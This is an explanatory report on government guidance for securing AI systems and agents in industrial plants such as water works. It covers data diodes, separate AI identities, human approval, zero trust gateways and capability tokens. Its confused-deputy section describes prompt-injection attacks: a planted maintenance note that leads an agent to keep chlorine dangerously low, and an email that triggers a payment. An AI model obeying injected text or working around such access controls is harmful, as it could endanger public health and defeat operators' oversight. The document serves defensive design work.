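Under the second principle, the agencies tell owners to check whether something they already have would meet the need. This decision affects access as well as spending, because owners who don't install an AI system don't have to grant it permissions.

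All four principles include advice on access. Overall, the guidance favours keeping the AI outside the plant network where possible. Where that isn't possible, it favours keeping a person or an ordinary controller between the AI and the equipment.

### Sending data out instead of letting the AI in

Suppose a supplier offers the water works a model that predicts pump failures and runs on the supplier's own server. The easiest installation gives that server a login to the plant's archive and an opening through the firewall, so it can fetch new readings at any time. Both are then always available, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's server can use them.

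CISA and its partners prefer a "push-based" design, in which a program inside the plant sends readings out and the AI has no lasting inbound access. They also accept a "brokered" design, in which the plant sends data to an intermediate server and the AI system collects it from there. For data that goes on to the business network, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are holding areas between the two networks where a record is kept of the files that pass through.

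| Arrangement | What an intruder on the AI server gains | What the plant gives up |
|---|---|---|
| AI server logs in and fetches data | A working login and an open route into the plant | Very little convenience |
| Plant pushes data through a firewall | A chance to reply when the plant connects | The supplier's ability to fetch extra data on request |
| Plant pushes data through a data diode | No route back over that link | Confirmation that the data arrived, and the price of the hardware |

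The firewall version still leaves a small risk of attack. On an ordinary network, a computer that receives data sends acknowledgements back, and an intruder could use those replies to attack the sending program if it has a flaw. That is much harder than using a stored password. A diode blocks all replies, but then the sending computer in the plant cannot detect that a file arrived damaged, so it has to repeat data or add extra data for correcting errors.

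The push-based design adds delay. If the staging buffer releases files every ten minutes, the model works with readings up to ten minutes old. That hardly matters when it is predicting a failure weeks ahead, but an agent that adjusts the chlorine dose every five minutes couldn't work that way. A strictly one-way link would also give the agent no means of sending the dose back. The design therefore settles how to give access to AI that only advises, but not to AI that controls equipment.

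Sending data out also creates copies that someone could steal. The agencies single out network diagrams, inventories and logic diagrams as documents that stay useful to attackers for a long time. Measurements such as pressure and voltage go out of date quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of them much longer.

To limit this, the agencies suggest sending only the features or summaries that the model requires. A feature is a number calculated from raw measurements. A vibration sensor that takes 10,000 readings a second produces 864 million a day, but the plant could send just the strength of the vibration at ten frequencies once an hour, or 240 numbers a day. Those numbers reveal less and use almost no network capacity. But engineers have to choose the frequencies in advance, and a new kind of fault might appear at one they left out.

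### Approved connections and a separate identity

Some AI systems need remote access, if only so that the supplier can maintain them. The agencies want plants to handle these like any other new OT system. Someone at the plant approves each new connection, which runs through the existing jump host or the buffer network between office and plant. This avoids creating a separate connection that people later forget, like the mobile network at the smaller Polish heat plant. It also slows the supplier down, because an engineer who could have fixed a fault from home at midnight has to wait for somebody to approve the session.

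The agencies also ask for logs that distinguish the AI's identity from those of people and ordinary machines. Suppose an AI agent changes the chlorine setpoint from 1.0 to 1.4 at 3:10 a.m. If it uses the night operator's account, or shares one with the program that backs up the archive, the change will be logged under the operator's name or the program's. If the agent has its own account, staff can see that it made the change, and they can disable that account without locking out the operator or stopping the backups.

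A separate account takes little work to set up on a modern supervisory server. Many old PLCs don't record who sent a command, though, so the server or gateway that passed it on has to. A separate name lets the log show which account caused damage, but it doesn't by itself limit what that account can do. An account called "dosing-agent" with an engineer's permissions can do as much damage as an engineer's account.

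An AI system's advice is harder to trace than its commands. If an assistant suggests a value and the operator types it in, an ordinary log records only that she entered it. The agencies recommend a timestamped audit trail of an AI system's inputs and outputs, which investigators could compare with the operator's entries. Investigators would also want to know which version of the model made the suggestion, because a supplier can replace a model without changing the product's name.

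### From a generator's sensor to a work order

The agencies' fictional company, which wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The example covers whether to adopt AI and doesn't set out the data's route. In a separate example about monitoring, the agencies describe a predictive maintenance system with read-only access to the plant's data. A company that combined the two might build something like this:

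1. A sensor on one of the generator's bearings measures vibration, and the archive stores the readings.
2. A program inside the plant calculates hourly summaries and pushes them to a staging buffer.
3. The AI server collects the summaries, compares them with records of past failures and estimates the chance of a failure within 30 days.
4. If the chance is high enough, a recommendation appears on the maintenance planner's screen.
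5. The planner sends a technician to check the bearing with a handheld instrument, then books the repair through the plant's usual approval process.
6. The technician shuts the generator down and replaces the bearing.

Only the last step changes anything physical, and the technician does it with her own permissions. The model's output is a message to a person who has weeks to check it. Letting the model stop the generator would save perhaps a few hours out of 720, so the principle of least privilege doesn't justify giving it that permission.

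An intruder who took over the AI server could report false failures or hide real ones. A missed failure could cost more than replacing a part too early. If the company had kept up its regular inspections, a missed failure would still leave it no worse off than before it bought the AI. However, the target of cutting maintenance costs by 15% gives managers a reason to drop some of those inspections.

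False alarms make a stronger case for read-only access. The agencies tell plants to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of real faults, which matters a great deal when faults are rare. Suppose the company has 100 generators, and in a typical month one of them is heading for failure. The model catches 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 5% of healthy generators. In an average month:

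real warnings = 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

false warnings = 99 × 0.05 = 4.95

share of warnings that are real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 15%

About 85% of the warnings from a model that sounds 90% accurate would be for healthy machines. With a planner checking each warning, the company wastes about five inspections a month. If the model could stop generators by itself, it would shut down about five healthy ones a month.

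Read access can also congest the network. The fictional company limits data gathering to 80% of the network's bandwidth to leave room for other traffic. That limit seems high if the same network carries commands.

### When AI updates the control logic

An agent at the water works might rewrite the PLC's program so that the pump responds faster when chlorine falls. Unlike a maintenance warning, the new program takes effect without a technician acting on it. It may also contain the limits that were supposed to restrain the agent. Disconnecting the agent or disabling its account would prevent further changes, but the new program would keep running.

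The agencies advise plants to keep a record of a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore a system from a backup. If an agent writes control logic, the backup has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Otherwise the agent could overwrite the backup along with the live program.

Where AI updates control logic, CISA and its partners recommend "safety thresholds, alternative sensor output, or state changes" to create points where a person steps in. At the water works, a threshold could hold the pump at its current speed and call the operator if the new logic commanded a speed above 60%. A second chlorine sensor could trigger the same response if the two readings differed by more than 0.2. The state change could be the PLC stopping its program to accept a new one, which an engineer would have to allow by turning the key.

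The word "or" lets owners choose just one of these measures, but they give different protection. In this example, the threshold and the second sensor react only after the new logic is running, whereas a person must turn the key before it can run. A plant that lets AI write control logic should have the key and at least one of the others, since the engineer who turns the key may miss the mistake.

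The agencies also want AI systems tested first on dedicated equipment, starting with simple simulations and working up to "hardware in the loop", where a real controller runs a simulated process. If testing each new program takes a day, an agent can't usefully rewrite the logic every hour. This favours letting the agent adjust a setpoint instead, because engineers can test the permitted range once and leave the logic unchanged.

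### Approving a command and watching the result

CISA and its partners advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, both for safety and because an AI system may not respond quickly enough for the process. They also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them."

That warning matters for how a plant applies the advice, because "a human in the loop" can mean two quite different jobs. One operator approves each command before it takes effect. Another watches the process and intervenes when something looks wrong. Watching only works if:

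time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

The storage tank in the earlier example takes two and a half hours to overflow, so an operator who needs half an hour to notice and five minutes to close the inlet has plenty of time. If the agent instead controls a valve on a 600-metre water main, closing it suddenly sends a pressure wave along the pipe at roughly 1,200 metres a second. The wave reaches the far end and returns in about one second, so the surge could burst the pipe before an operator could react. Either someone has to approve the command first, or the valve's own controller has to limit how fast the valve closes.

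Requiring an operator to approve every change is impractical. An agent that proposes a change every five minutes makes 288 requests a day. At two minutes each, checking them would take 9.6 hours, and the operator would probably start approving them unread. Instead, the operator could approve a narrow range at the start of each shift. The agent could then make changes within that range and request approval only for changes outside it.

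In its summary of the guidance, the NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the nine publishers, recommends a human in the loop for critical decisions. This is easier to staff, but the agencies provide no test for which decisions are critical, so owners still have to work that out. They can start with the comparison of times. A command needs approval if it could cause serious harm before anyone could reverse it and no independent limit would stop it.

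The approver also needs something to check the request against. The agencies suggest training staff to test an AI system's output using other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also see human oversight as a way to keep staff in practice for emergencies. That seems right for an operator who works out the dose herself before looking at the agent's answer, but just clicking "approve" is poor preparation for running a plant by hand.

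CISA and its partners want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds chosen in advance for when to switch. They also want plants' emergency plans to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. These measures cover both a model that gradually becomes less accurate as the process changes and one that stops working because its supplier's servers are down. The drawback is that owners have to maintain controls they rarely use.

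Conventional automatic control is a more dependable fallback than manual operation. Google's cooling system could return to its old automatic rules, but few respondents in the survey cited by the OT Cyber Coalition were confident that their plants could run by hand for more than two days. A plant that removes its conventional controls and lists manual operation as its backup may therefore have no dependable fallback.

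### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies' firmest position is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, mainly because these models may not be reliable enough. They also point out that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A shutdown system should respond the same way every time it receives the same dangerous reading.

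The agencies do not object in general to automatic safety decisions. Safety instrumented systems already make them, and the agencies even count some of these systems as AI under a broad definition that includes fixed logic. Language models differ because nobody can work out what they will do by reading them, whereas an engineer can read a rule that stops a pump when chlorine exceeds 4.0 milligrams per litre and work out what it will do at 3.9 and 4.1.

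Language models have improved quickly since December 2025, so it is reasonable to ask whether the position still holds. A better model might well make fewer mistakes than the one the agencies had in mind. The owners of a safety system need evidence of how rarely it fails, though, and good average performance doesn't provide that. The rule of thumb that applied to the dosing agent's 1,000 trial tasks shows how many tests they would need:

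| Failure rate the owners can accept | Tests needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

A simulator could run 3,000 tests fairly quickly, but knowing whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones is much harder, because real emergencies are rare and often involve several faults at once. An intruder would also search for the input that makes the model fail, so a low failure rate on random tests is weak evidence that the model would withstand an attack. The owners also have to start the tests over each time the supplier changes the model.

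The agencies don't define where a safety decision begins. An assistant that summarises 200 alarms for an operator makes no decision, but if it leaves out the critical one, she may not shut the process down in time. The independent shutdown still protects against that mistake as long as it doesn't use the assistant's summary as an input. The operator should also be able to see the original alarms.

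### AI inside a supplier's product

Owners can keep AI outside the plant only if they know where it is. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They also warn that if a supplier isn't open about its products, owners could be unaware of functions that connect to outside systems or change how engineers normally work.

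The joint guidance recommends using the purchase contract to set terms for AI features in a supplier's product. The supplier should explain what the features do, where the models run and what happens to the plant's data. It should also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the product's components, and tell customers if it finds that the AI can give bad advice or take an inappropriate action. Owners should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection. The contract should state when AI features can be on or off and give the operator control over switching them.

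The ability to turn off AI features matters most for controlling access. If an update to the supervisory software adds an assistant that can write setpoints, the assistant gains that access without anyone at the plant deciding to grant it. An operator who can keep the feature off has time to decide whether to allow it. Before buying the product, the plant can run it for a day with its AI features disabled to check that the ordinary controls still work.

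A feature can also change after the plant has approved it. In *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, written for the electric utility consultancy Ampyx Cyber, Keirsten Brager describes how suppliers add functions to installed software, enable new connections and widen the permissions of service accounts, often without the utility asking. A change in permissions can let a read-only feature write data or execute commands. Brager recommends reviewing the access decision again when this happens and recording the permissions before and after.

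A new model version is harder to catch because it can change the tool's behaviour without changing any permissions. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that such an update may not affect any item in the configuration record that US grid rules require, so it may never trigger the utility's change process. A contract that requires notice of new versions would help, though a small waterworks has little power to demand one from a large supplier. Refusing all updates isn't a good answer either, because some fix security flaws.

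Suppliers can also end up with authority over many plants. According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, auditors from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found affiliates and outside companies controlling several operators' generation from a single control point. Each operator had rated its own systems as low impact, although the combined generation met the criteria for a higher rating. The auditors didn't blame AI for this, but a supplier whose AI adjusts 50 small plants could create the same problem, and no owner would see it by looking only at its own permissions.

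The agencies' preferred design, in which the plant pushes data out to a separate AI system, doesn't help much when the AI runs inside a controller, as it does in products like Yokogawa's new one. The plant then has to rely on the protections inside the controller.

### Voluntary advice and binding rules

The agencies state that all actions under the 25-page guidance are voluntary. Plants with spare staff and money will probably follow it more closely than those without. Greig reports that attacks in 2026 affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and should never have been on the internet. Owners who haven't changed a default password are unlikely to build an audited staging buffer because of voluntary guidance. The OT Cyber Coalition responded by asking CISA for binding rules, but only for OT that federal agencies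 own, which would leave out most town waterworks.

Some operators do face binding rules, but these treat AI as a tool, not as a holder of access. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the grid, which FERC approves in the US. A commentary on Energy Central notes that almost all of them predate generative AI and neither endorse nor prohibit it. On 13 October 2026, FERC's staff reported that tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were increasingly present in networks the standards cover. According to Ampyx Cyber, the staff tied the access these tools "facilitate" to three requirements of CIP-004-7, on granting access, revoking it and protecting system information. That standard concerns personnel, and the staff report created no new one for agents. CIP-003-9 adds controls on suppliers' remote access to lower-impact systems; ReliabilityFirst's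 *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) lists its start date as 1 April 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, or in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic. High-risk systems must meet requirements for logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. These rules were originally due to apply to such uses from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027, so a plant should confirm which date now applies. The Act places duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems, and has no category for an agent that holds its own permissions.

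The guidance's acknowledgements name BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and some Australian infrastructure organisations as contributors. All the companies except BP sell security products and stand to gain from advice to install anomaly detection or inspect outgoing data. But owners who follow the advice to try existing technology first, or to keep AI off the plant network, may well buy less. The list includes no major AI developer and none of the big makers of industrial controllers, who would know most about how AI gets into their products.

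The agencies report no trials of the measures they recommend, so their case rests on engineering judgement. That case is fairly strong for one-way transfer, because the hardware's effect doesn't depend on how the AI behaves. It is weaker for human oversight, which depends heavily on how many requests an operator handles and what she can check them against.

The main problem for a plant owner writing an access policy is the guidance's lack of detail. CISA and its partners mention access controls several times but never give a sample rule. A usable rule for the pump-failure model might allow the identity "pump-model" to read vibration and temperature from the copied archive, from one named server, until 30 June, and name the manager who can renew that permission. The guidance supports the separate identity and read-only access, but gives no advice on how long the permission should last, who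 should be able to extend it, or which component should block the model's access once it expires.

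## The 2026 US guide to zero trust in operational technology

When a model's permission expires, some component has to start refusing its requests. Zero trust is an approach to security that makes such refusals routine, because it gives no person, program or device access merely for being on a particular network. A conventional office network has a firewall at its edge, and a computer inside has broad access. Under zero trust, an engineer's laptop has to pass the same kind of checks in the control room as in a hotel.

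*Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 reference document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits the term "zero trust" to John Kindervag of the research company Forrester. The document deals mainly with office systems. On 29 April 2026, CISA, the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State published a 28-page guide to adapting the approach to plants. CISA (2026) announced it as a way to accelerate adoption, but the guide warns that applying office zero trust wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible."

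The guide covers access to plants in general and never mentions AI, so readers have to infer what it implies for an AI system. It assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. That seems realistic given Booz Allen's tests, in which models that got past the perimeter soon reached the controllers.

### One request through a gateway

Suppose the operator at the waterworks again raises the chlorine setpoint from 1.0 to 1.2, but the owners have since put a gateway in front of the PLC. In NIST's terms, the gateway is the policy enforcement point, and the policy decision point is a program on a separate permission server.

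1. The supervisory software sends the new setpoint to the gateway, because the only cable to the PLC runs through it.
2. The gateway holds the request and asks the decision point about it, passing on the operator's account, the computer she is using and the setpoint she wants to change.
3. The decision point confirms her identity and looks up the rules. It can also consider the time of day, or whether her computer has missed a security update.
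4. It logs its decision and sends the gateway a yes or a no.
5. After a yes, the gateway passes 1.2 to the PLC. After a no, the PLC never receives the request.

The intruders at Kyivoblenergo bypassed the operators' screens by sending commands from their own program. A gateway on the only route to the equipment would have checked those commands too, although it might have allowed them if the intruders had used a stolen operator account.

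NIST describes granting access one session at a time. If the operator's session stays open all shift, anyone who takes over her screen can use it without logging in again. The gateway could request a new access decision before every write, but each decision takes time and requires the server to be running.

That overhead limits where the check can go. If the PLC runs ten cycles a second and needed approval for each pump command, it would make 864,000 requests a day, and a slow server could disrupt the dosing. The operator may change the setpoint only a few times a day. The check therefore belongs on changes to setpoints and control logic, while the loop from sensor to PLC to pump runs without it.

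### Office methods that can endanger a plant

The Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, published in November 2025 for US military sites, warns that ordinary IT security can be "potentially dangerous" in OT. Account lockouts are one example. Many office systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. At a plant, an intruder could lock out every operator by repeatedly entering wrong passwords for each account. Stouffer and colleagues suggest raising an alarm instead, and enforcing lockouts only on accounts and systems that the plant doesn't need for continuous operation.

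Antivirus software causes a similar problem. In an office it can quarantine a suspicious file at once, but in a plant that file might be part of the software that runs the process. Stouffer and colleagues therefore favour a notification over automatic quarantine. CISA warns that the active scanning common in offices can knock an old controller offline, so even listing devices needs care.

Encryption hides a message from eavesdroppers, while a digital signature lets the receiver check who sent the message and whether anyone altered it. Both usually rely on certificates, which expire. CISA considers signatures generally safer for OT because an expired certificate won't stop operations if the messages remain readable. That is true only if the receiver accepts messages whose signatures it can't verify. Owners who choose this setting keep the plant running but lose the protection of the signature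 until someone renews the certificate.

These problems take longer to fix because the equipment lasts for decades. As old components wear out, CISA recommends replacing them with ones that have logging, secure protocols and proper logins. Until then, it recommends "compensating controls", which protect a weak device from the outside.

### Dividing the plant and guarding the ways in

Segmentation means dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them. Office networks are often divided by department. CISA advises plants to divide theirs by process instead, and to make sure each zone can run without the others. The water works could put chlorine dosing in one zone and the storage tank in another, each with its own PLC and operator's screen. Dosing would then continue if the link between the zones failed. The extra screens and servers cost money and need maintenance.

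Microsegmentation limits an intruder's movement within a zone, which a firewall between zones cannot do. It divides the zone into smaller parts, down to separate read and write permissions for single values in a PLC. With five accounts and 400 points, that means 4,000 decisions, because each account needs separate read and write settings for each point. That is too many to maintain by hand for long, but it becomes manageable if the gateway blocks everything by default and the owners list only the permitted combinations, perhaps a few dozen.

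A mistake in that list can block a command the plant needs. CISA wants changes to zero trust rules to go through the same review as other engineering changes, including safety and operational checks, with a full backup before and after. That will frustrate security staff who are used to changing a firewall rule in minutes. The process also requires someone with authority over both the equipment and the network. An OT security specialist told Greig that at most sites the power systems and chillers belong to a facilities team, while the network belongs to the chief information officer.

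The separate OT directory that CISA calls for also helps protect the plant when office logins are stolen. Intruders such as Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies tie to China, have stolen account data from office directories, which they could use to get into a plant that accepts the same logins. Separate directories close this route unless people reuse their passwords. However, when an engineer leaves, someone has to remember to close two accounts.

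For remote access, CISA strongly recommends a jump host as the only entry point. The jump host can require a password and a second factor even when the equipment behind it supports neither, and it can record the session. The intrusion at the large Polish heat and power plant showed why the second factor matters. CISA also advises patching these entry devices more often than the equipment behind them. Stouffer and colleagues add that staff should be able to disconnect remote access without disturbing the process, and should be trained to do so.

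Privileged access management puts tighter controls on the accounts that can do the most damage. A password vault stores their passwords and changes them regularly. "Just-in-time" access switches an account on only when someone needs it. If a contractor connects four times a year for three hours, the account works for 12 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a stolen password is useless more than 99% of the time. Approval has to be quick, though, because a contractor who waits two days for access may well install a modem. CISA warns that delays can lead to this kind of "shadow IT", meaning equipment or connections that staff set up without permission.

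The last substitute is passive monitoring, in which a device receives a copy of the network traffic and sends nothing to the controllers. CISA describes two ways to detect problems in that copy, neither of which blocks commands by itself. Baseline detection learns what normal traffic looks like and flags departures from it. A baseline learned in August may cause false alarms all winter. Specification-based detection uses rules that engineers write, such as "only the supervisory server changes the chlorine setpoint". It needs no learning period but misses whatever the engineers didn't think of.

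The guide reports no measurements of how well any of these substitutes work. The Department of War has done more to make its sites adopt them. MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* reports that the department's document lists 105 activities, 84 of which are in the minimum level. Sites can drop an activity that doesn't apply if they document the reason. A town waterworks with one engineer could not do all 84 activities at once, and would probably do better to start by changing the default passwords.

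### A gateway for a controller that cannot check identities

Modbus, a common industrial protocol, shows why an old PLC can't apply such rules itself. A basic Modbus write command contains a code meaning "write", the address of a memory location and the new value. It has no field for the sender's identity, so the PLC can't refuse commands from the wrong person.

The gateway can make that check on the PLC's behalf. The supervisory server logs in to the gateway over an encrypted connection and sends its request. The gateway checks the request against the rules, then sends an ordinary Modbus message to the PLC, which needs no modification. CISA recommends wrapping old protocols in this kind of encrypted tunnel when a plant can't use secure versions of them. At the water works, the rules might look like this:

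| Request | Gateway's response |
|---|---|
| Archive reads the chlorine level | Pass |
| Archive writes any value | Block |
| Operator writes a chlorine setpoint from 0.8 to 2.0 | Pass |
| Operator writes a chlorine setpoint of 12 | Block and raise an alarm |
| Engineer loads a new program in an approved maintenance period | Pass |
| Anything else | Block |

To apply the third and fourth rules, the gateway has to parse the address and value in each Modbus message. A simpler firewall checks only the sender and recipient, so it would have to allow both 1.2 and 12 or block both.

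Everything between the gateway and the PLC remains exposed. NIST calls this kind of area an "implicit trust zone" and compares it to the departure area of an airport, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and nobody checks them again. Someone who opens the cabinet and plugs a laptop into the PLC, or reaches it through a forgotten modem, bypasses the gateway. If one gateway protects six PLCs, an intruder who takes over one may be able to command the other five.

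Owners can shrink the exposed area by giving each important PLC its own gateway and putting both in the same locked cabinet. The Department of War treats locked doors, fences and cameras as a supplement to digital checks, and concedes that those checks may fail once an intruder has physical access. Each added gateway is another device to patch, and a flaw in its software could give an intruder every permission it enforces.

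### What this implies for an AI system

CISA tells plants to treat an account as privileged if it can compromise the safety or integrity of OT. By that test, an AI agent that can change the chlorine setpoint has a privileged account, even if the directory lists it as an ordinary user. The plant should then keep the agent's credential in a vault and record its sessions, as it would for an engineer's account. A model that only reads a copy of the archive would not need these controls.

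Some of the measures don't work well for AI. A person can confirm a login with a code from a phone, but an agent that logs in every five minutes has no phone and nobody beside it to type the code. One substitute is to keep the agent's key in a security chip on one computer, which stops a thief from using it elsewhere but gives no protection against an intruder on that computer. NIST warned in 2020 that AI managing network security may face weaker login requirements than a person, and that an attacker might trick it into acting on the attacker's behalf. How such software should authenticate itself was still an open issue then. The 2026 guidance on AI agents discusses checking each of their requests.

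The agent also makes monitoring harder. A setpoint change at 3 a.m. would stand out without the agent, but when the agent makes 288 changes a day, an intruder's change looks much like the others. Staff therefore need a rule about which values are acceptable as well as a baseline of normal traffic.

The gateway cannot check commands from AI that runs inside the controller, as Yokogawa's new product reportedly does, because those commands do not pass through it.

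### When the permission server is unreachable

Suppose a storm at 2 a.m. washes dirt into the reservoir and cuts the link to the head office, where the permission server runs. The chlorine level is falling, and the operator wants to raise the setpoint to 1.4. The gateway has her request but can't get a decision from the server.

A server that is reachable 99.9% of the time is unreachable for almost nine hours a year. NIST suggests running copies in several places. If two servers fail independently, both are unreachable 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. But the storm can cut both links at once, so the failures aren't independent, and it is also the reason the operator needs to act. A copy inside the treatment plant would help more than a second one in a distant data centre, and it fits CISA's advice to make each zone self-sufficient. The local copy can fail too, so the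 owners still have to decide what the gateway does when it gets no answer.

| Gateway's rule during the outage | Operator | AI agent | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny all requests | Has to go to the pump and use its manual switch | Can't change the dose | Nobody can respond from the control room |
| Use recently cached permissions | Can work until they expire | Can work until they expire | An account that the plant has just disabled may still work |
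| Allow emergency local access | Can work under a special account | Has no such account | Someone may use the account without an emergency |

Denying everything keeps out an intruder with a stolen password, but it also lets intruders disable the control room just by cutting a cable or flooding the server with traffic. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Industrial Communication Networks* (2013), which summarises an international standard for plant security, states that security measures should not be able to cause the loss of essential functions, including emergency procedures, though the temporary loss of a nonessential function may be acceptable.

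With cached permissions, the gateway remembers recent decisions and applies them until they expire. It also needs a way to confirm the operator's identity without the server, such as a key stored on her workstation. Caching creates a delay in withdrawing access:

longest time a withdrawn permission can survive = cache lifetime

If permissions last 12 hours and the gateway last refreshed them at 1:45 a.m., an account that the head office disables at 1:50 a.m. could keep working until 1:45 p.m. An intruder who expects to lose a stolen account might cut the link to keep using it. A permission's lifetime should therefore depend on the damage it could allow. Twelve hours may be reasonable for an operator's setpoint changes, but permission to load new control logic shouldn't be cached at all.

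Emergency local access uses a break-glass account that the gateway must be able to check by itself, so that the account still works during the server failure it is meant to cover. This is easy to get wrong if the same directory stores every password. The account's password might be in a sealed envelope in the control room. When the operator uses the account, an alarm sounds, the gateway logs each command, and the account stops working after an hour unless she renews it. The limit of 2.0 in the PLC's logic still applies. Afterwards, someone reviews the log and changes the password.

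Owners should check that their software can do this. The international standard's access requirements include "supervisor override", which lets a supervisor temporarily bypass the normal permissions. *IEC 62443 FR*, a documentation page for the supervisory product WinCC OA, marks that requirement "Fail". A plant with such a product might have to build the override into the gateway or rely on the pump's manual switch.

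CISA doesn't compare these three rules or suggest how long a cached permission should last. For a human operator, the best arrangement is probably cached permissions that cover her shift, then a break-glass account, with the manual switch available throughout. She may know things that no rule covers, and she can test the water by hand before she acts.

An AI agent should lose its write access much sooner. If it changes the dose every five minutes, a ten-minute cache would let it keep working through a brief network fault. After that, the gateway should refuse its commands and the PLC should return to its ordinary program. The town loses only a little efficiency, so the agent's work is nonessential in the sense the standard allows. The agent can keep reading data because its advice may still help the operator.

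The agent should not have a break-glass account. Those accounts depend on someone judging that an emergency is real and answering for the decision later. An intruder who controls the agent's inputs could fake an emergency at any time.

This answer assumes that something other than the AI can run the process. At the Yokkaichi chemical plant, an operator would have to take over the two valves when the gateway cut off the AI. If no operator is there, refusing the AI's commands could cause an accident. Stouffer and colleagues note more generally that the right failure state depends on the process, since a valve that closes when it fails may cut off cooling. The owners of such a plant should decide in advance how it will shut down safely without the AI, then test the plan by disconnecting the permission server during a planned shutdown.

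## The 2026 Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

CISA and five other agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, two days after the zero trust guide appeared. The other agencies were the Australian Signals Directorate, the NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Their five countries form the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance. *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the 30-page document as the alliance's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agentic AI.

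The guidance covers agents in IT environments, mainly those built on large language models. The agencies wrote it partly for operators of critical infrastructure, but for AI governance in OT they refer readers to the joint guidance of December 2025. A water utility could apply the new document directly to an agent that orders spare parts from the office network, but it would have to combine the two documents itself for an agent that changes the chlorine dose.

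The advice on identities and permissions carries over fairly well to industrial systems, because it doesn't depend on what the agent controls. Other advice needs changing, such as the recommendation by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to set agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That works for an agent that orders parts, but if an agent sets two valves on a distillation column, as at Yokkaichi, stopping leaves both valves where they were while the process keeps changing. Stopping is safe only if an operator or an ordinary controller is ready to take over.

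### What privileges determine

The agencies' central claim is that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. This is nearly true by definition for direct damage, as in the earlier comparison of 400 writable points with 3.

An agent's privileges are a better guide to the worst damage it can do than to how likely that damage is. Suppose two agents can each write only the chlorine setpoint. One reads only the chlorine sensor, while the other also reads maintenance notes. Both can do the same damage, but many more people could cause it through the second agent, by writing something in the notes.

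Indirect damage is harder to limit. An agent with no write access can still change the dose if another agent acts on its reports without checking them. The owners therefore need to consider both what each agent's own account permits and what the agent can get other agents and people to do.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was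 using.

*Careful adoption* applies the same idea to agents: a confused deputy is a trusted component that someone induces to use its authority for a person who lacks it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a precise condition:

the user may not access the resource, but the agent may

If the agent then carries out the user's request with its own permissions, it becomes a confused deputy. In the paper's example, an employee who can't open the personnel database asks an agent for all staff salaries, and the agent looks them up.

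The agencies' hypothetical purchasing agent fails in the same way. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only once, at the start. The table compares that case with an invented equivalent at the water works.

| | Agencies' purchasing example | Invented plant equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's job | Approve purchases and write to suppliers | Plan maintenance and adjust the dose around it |
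| Agent's access | Finance systems, email, contracts | Maintenance notes, work orders, chlorine setpoint |
| Attacker's way in | A minor tool connected to the agent | A contractor's login for maintenance notes |
| What the attacker can't do directly | Change contracts or approve payments | Change the setpoint |
| What the agent does for the attacker | Changes contracts and approves payments | Holds the setpoint at 0.8 for three days |
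| What the log shows | A trusted agent at work | "maintenance-agent" making a permitted change |

In the plant version, the attacker writes in a note that a sensor calibration requires a steady low dose. The gateway passes the agent's command because 0.8 is within the permitted range. After three days, water at the far end of the town's pipes may have too little disinfectant.

One remedy is to require permission from both parties:

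permitted actions = what the agent may do ∩ what the requester may do

The symbol ∩ means actions that appear in both lists. The contractor may write notes but not setpoints, so the gateway would refuse the request, but only if it can identify the contractor as its source. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) shows how that information gets lost. In its example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise invoices, and one message in the inbox contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the request.

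Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for their own output. A user without a capability for the billing file couldn't give one to the compiler. At the water works, an operator could give the agent a token for chlorine setpoints from 0.9 to 1.2 that expires at 6 p.m. A contractor's note wouldn't include a token, but if the agent already held the operator's token when it read the note, the note could still influence the dose within those limits.

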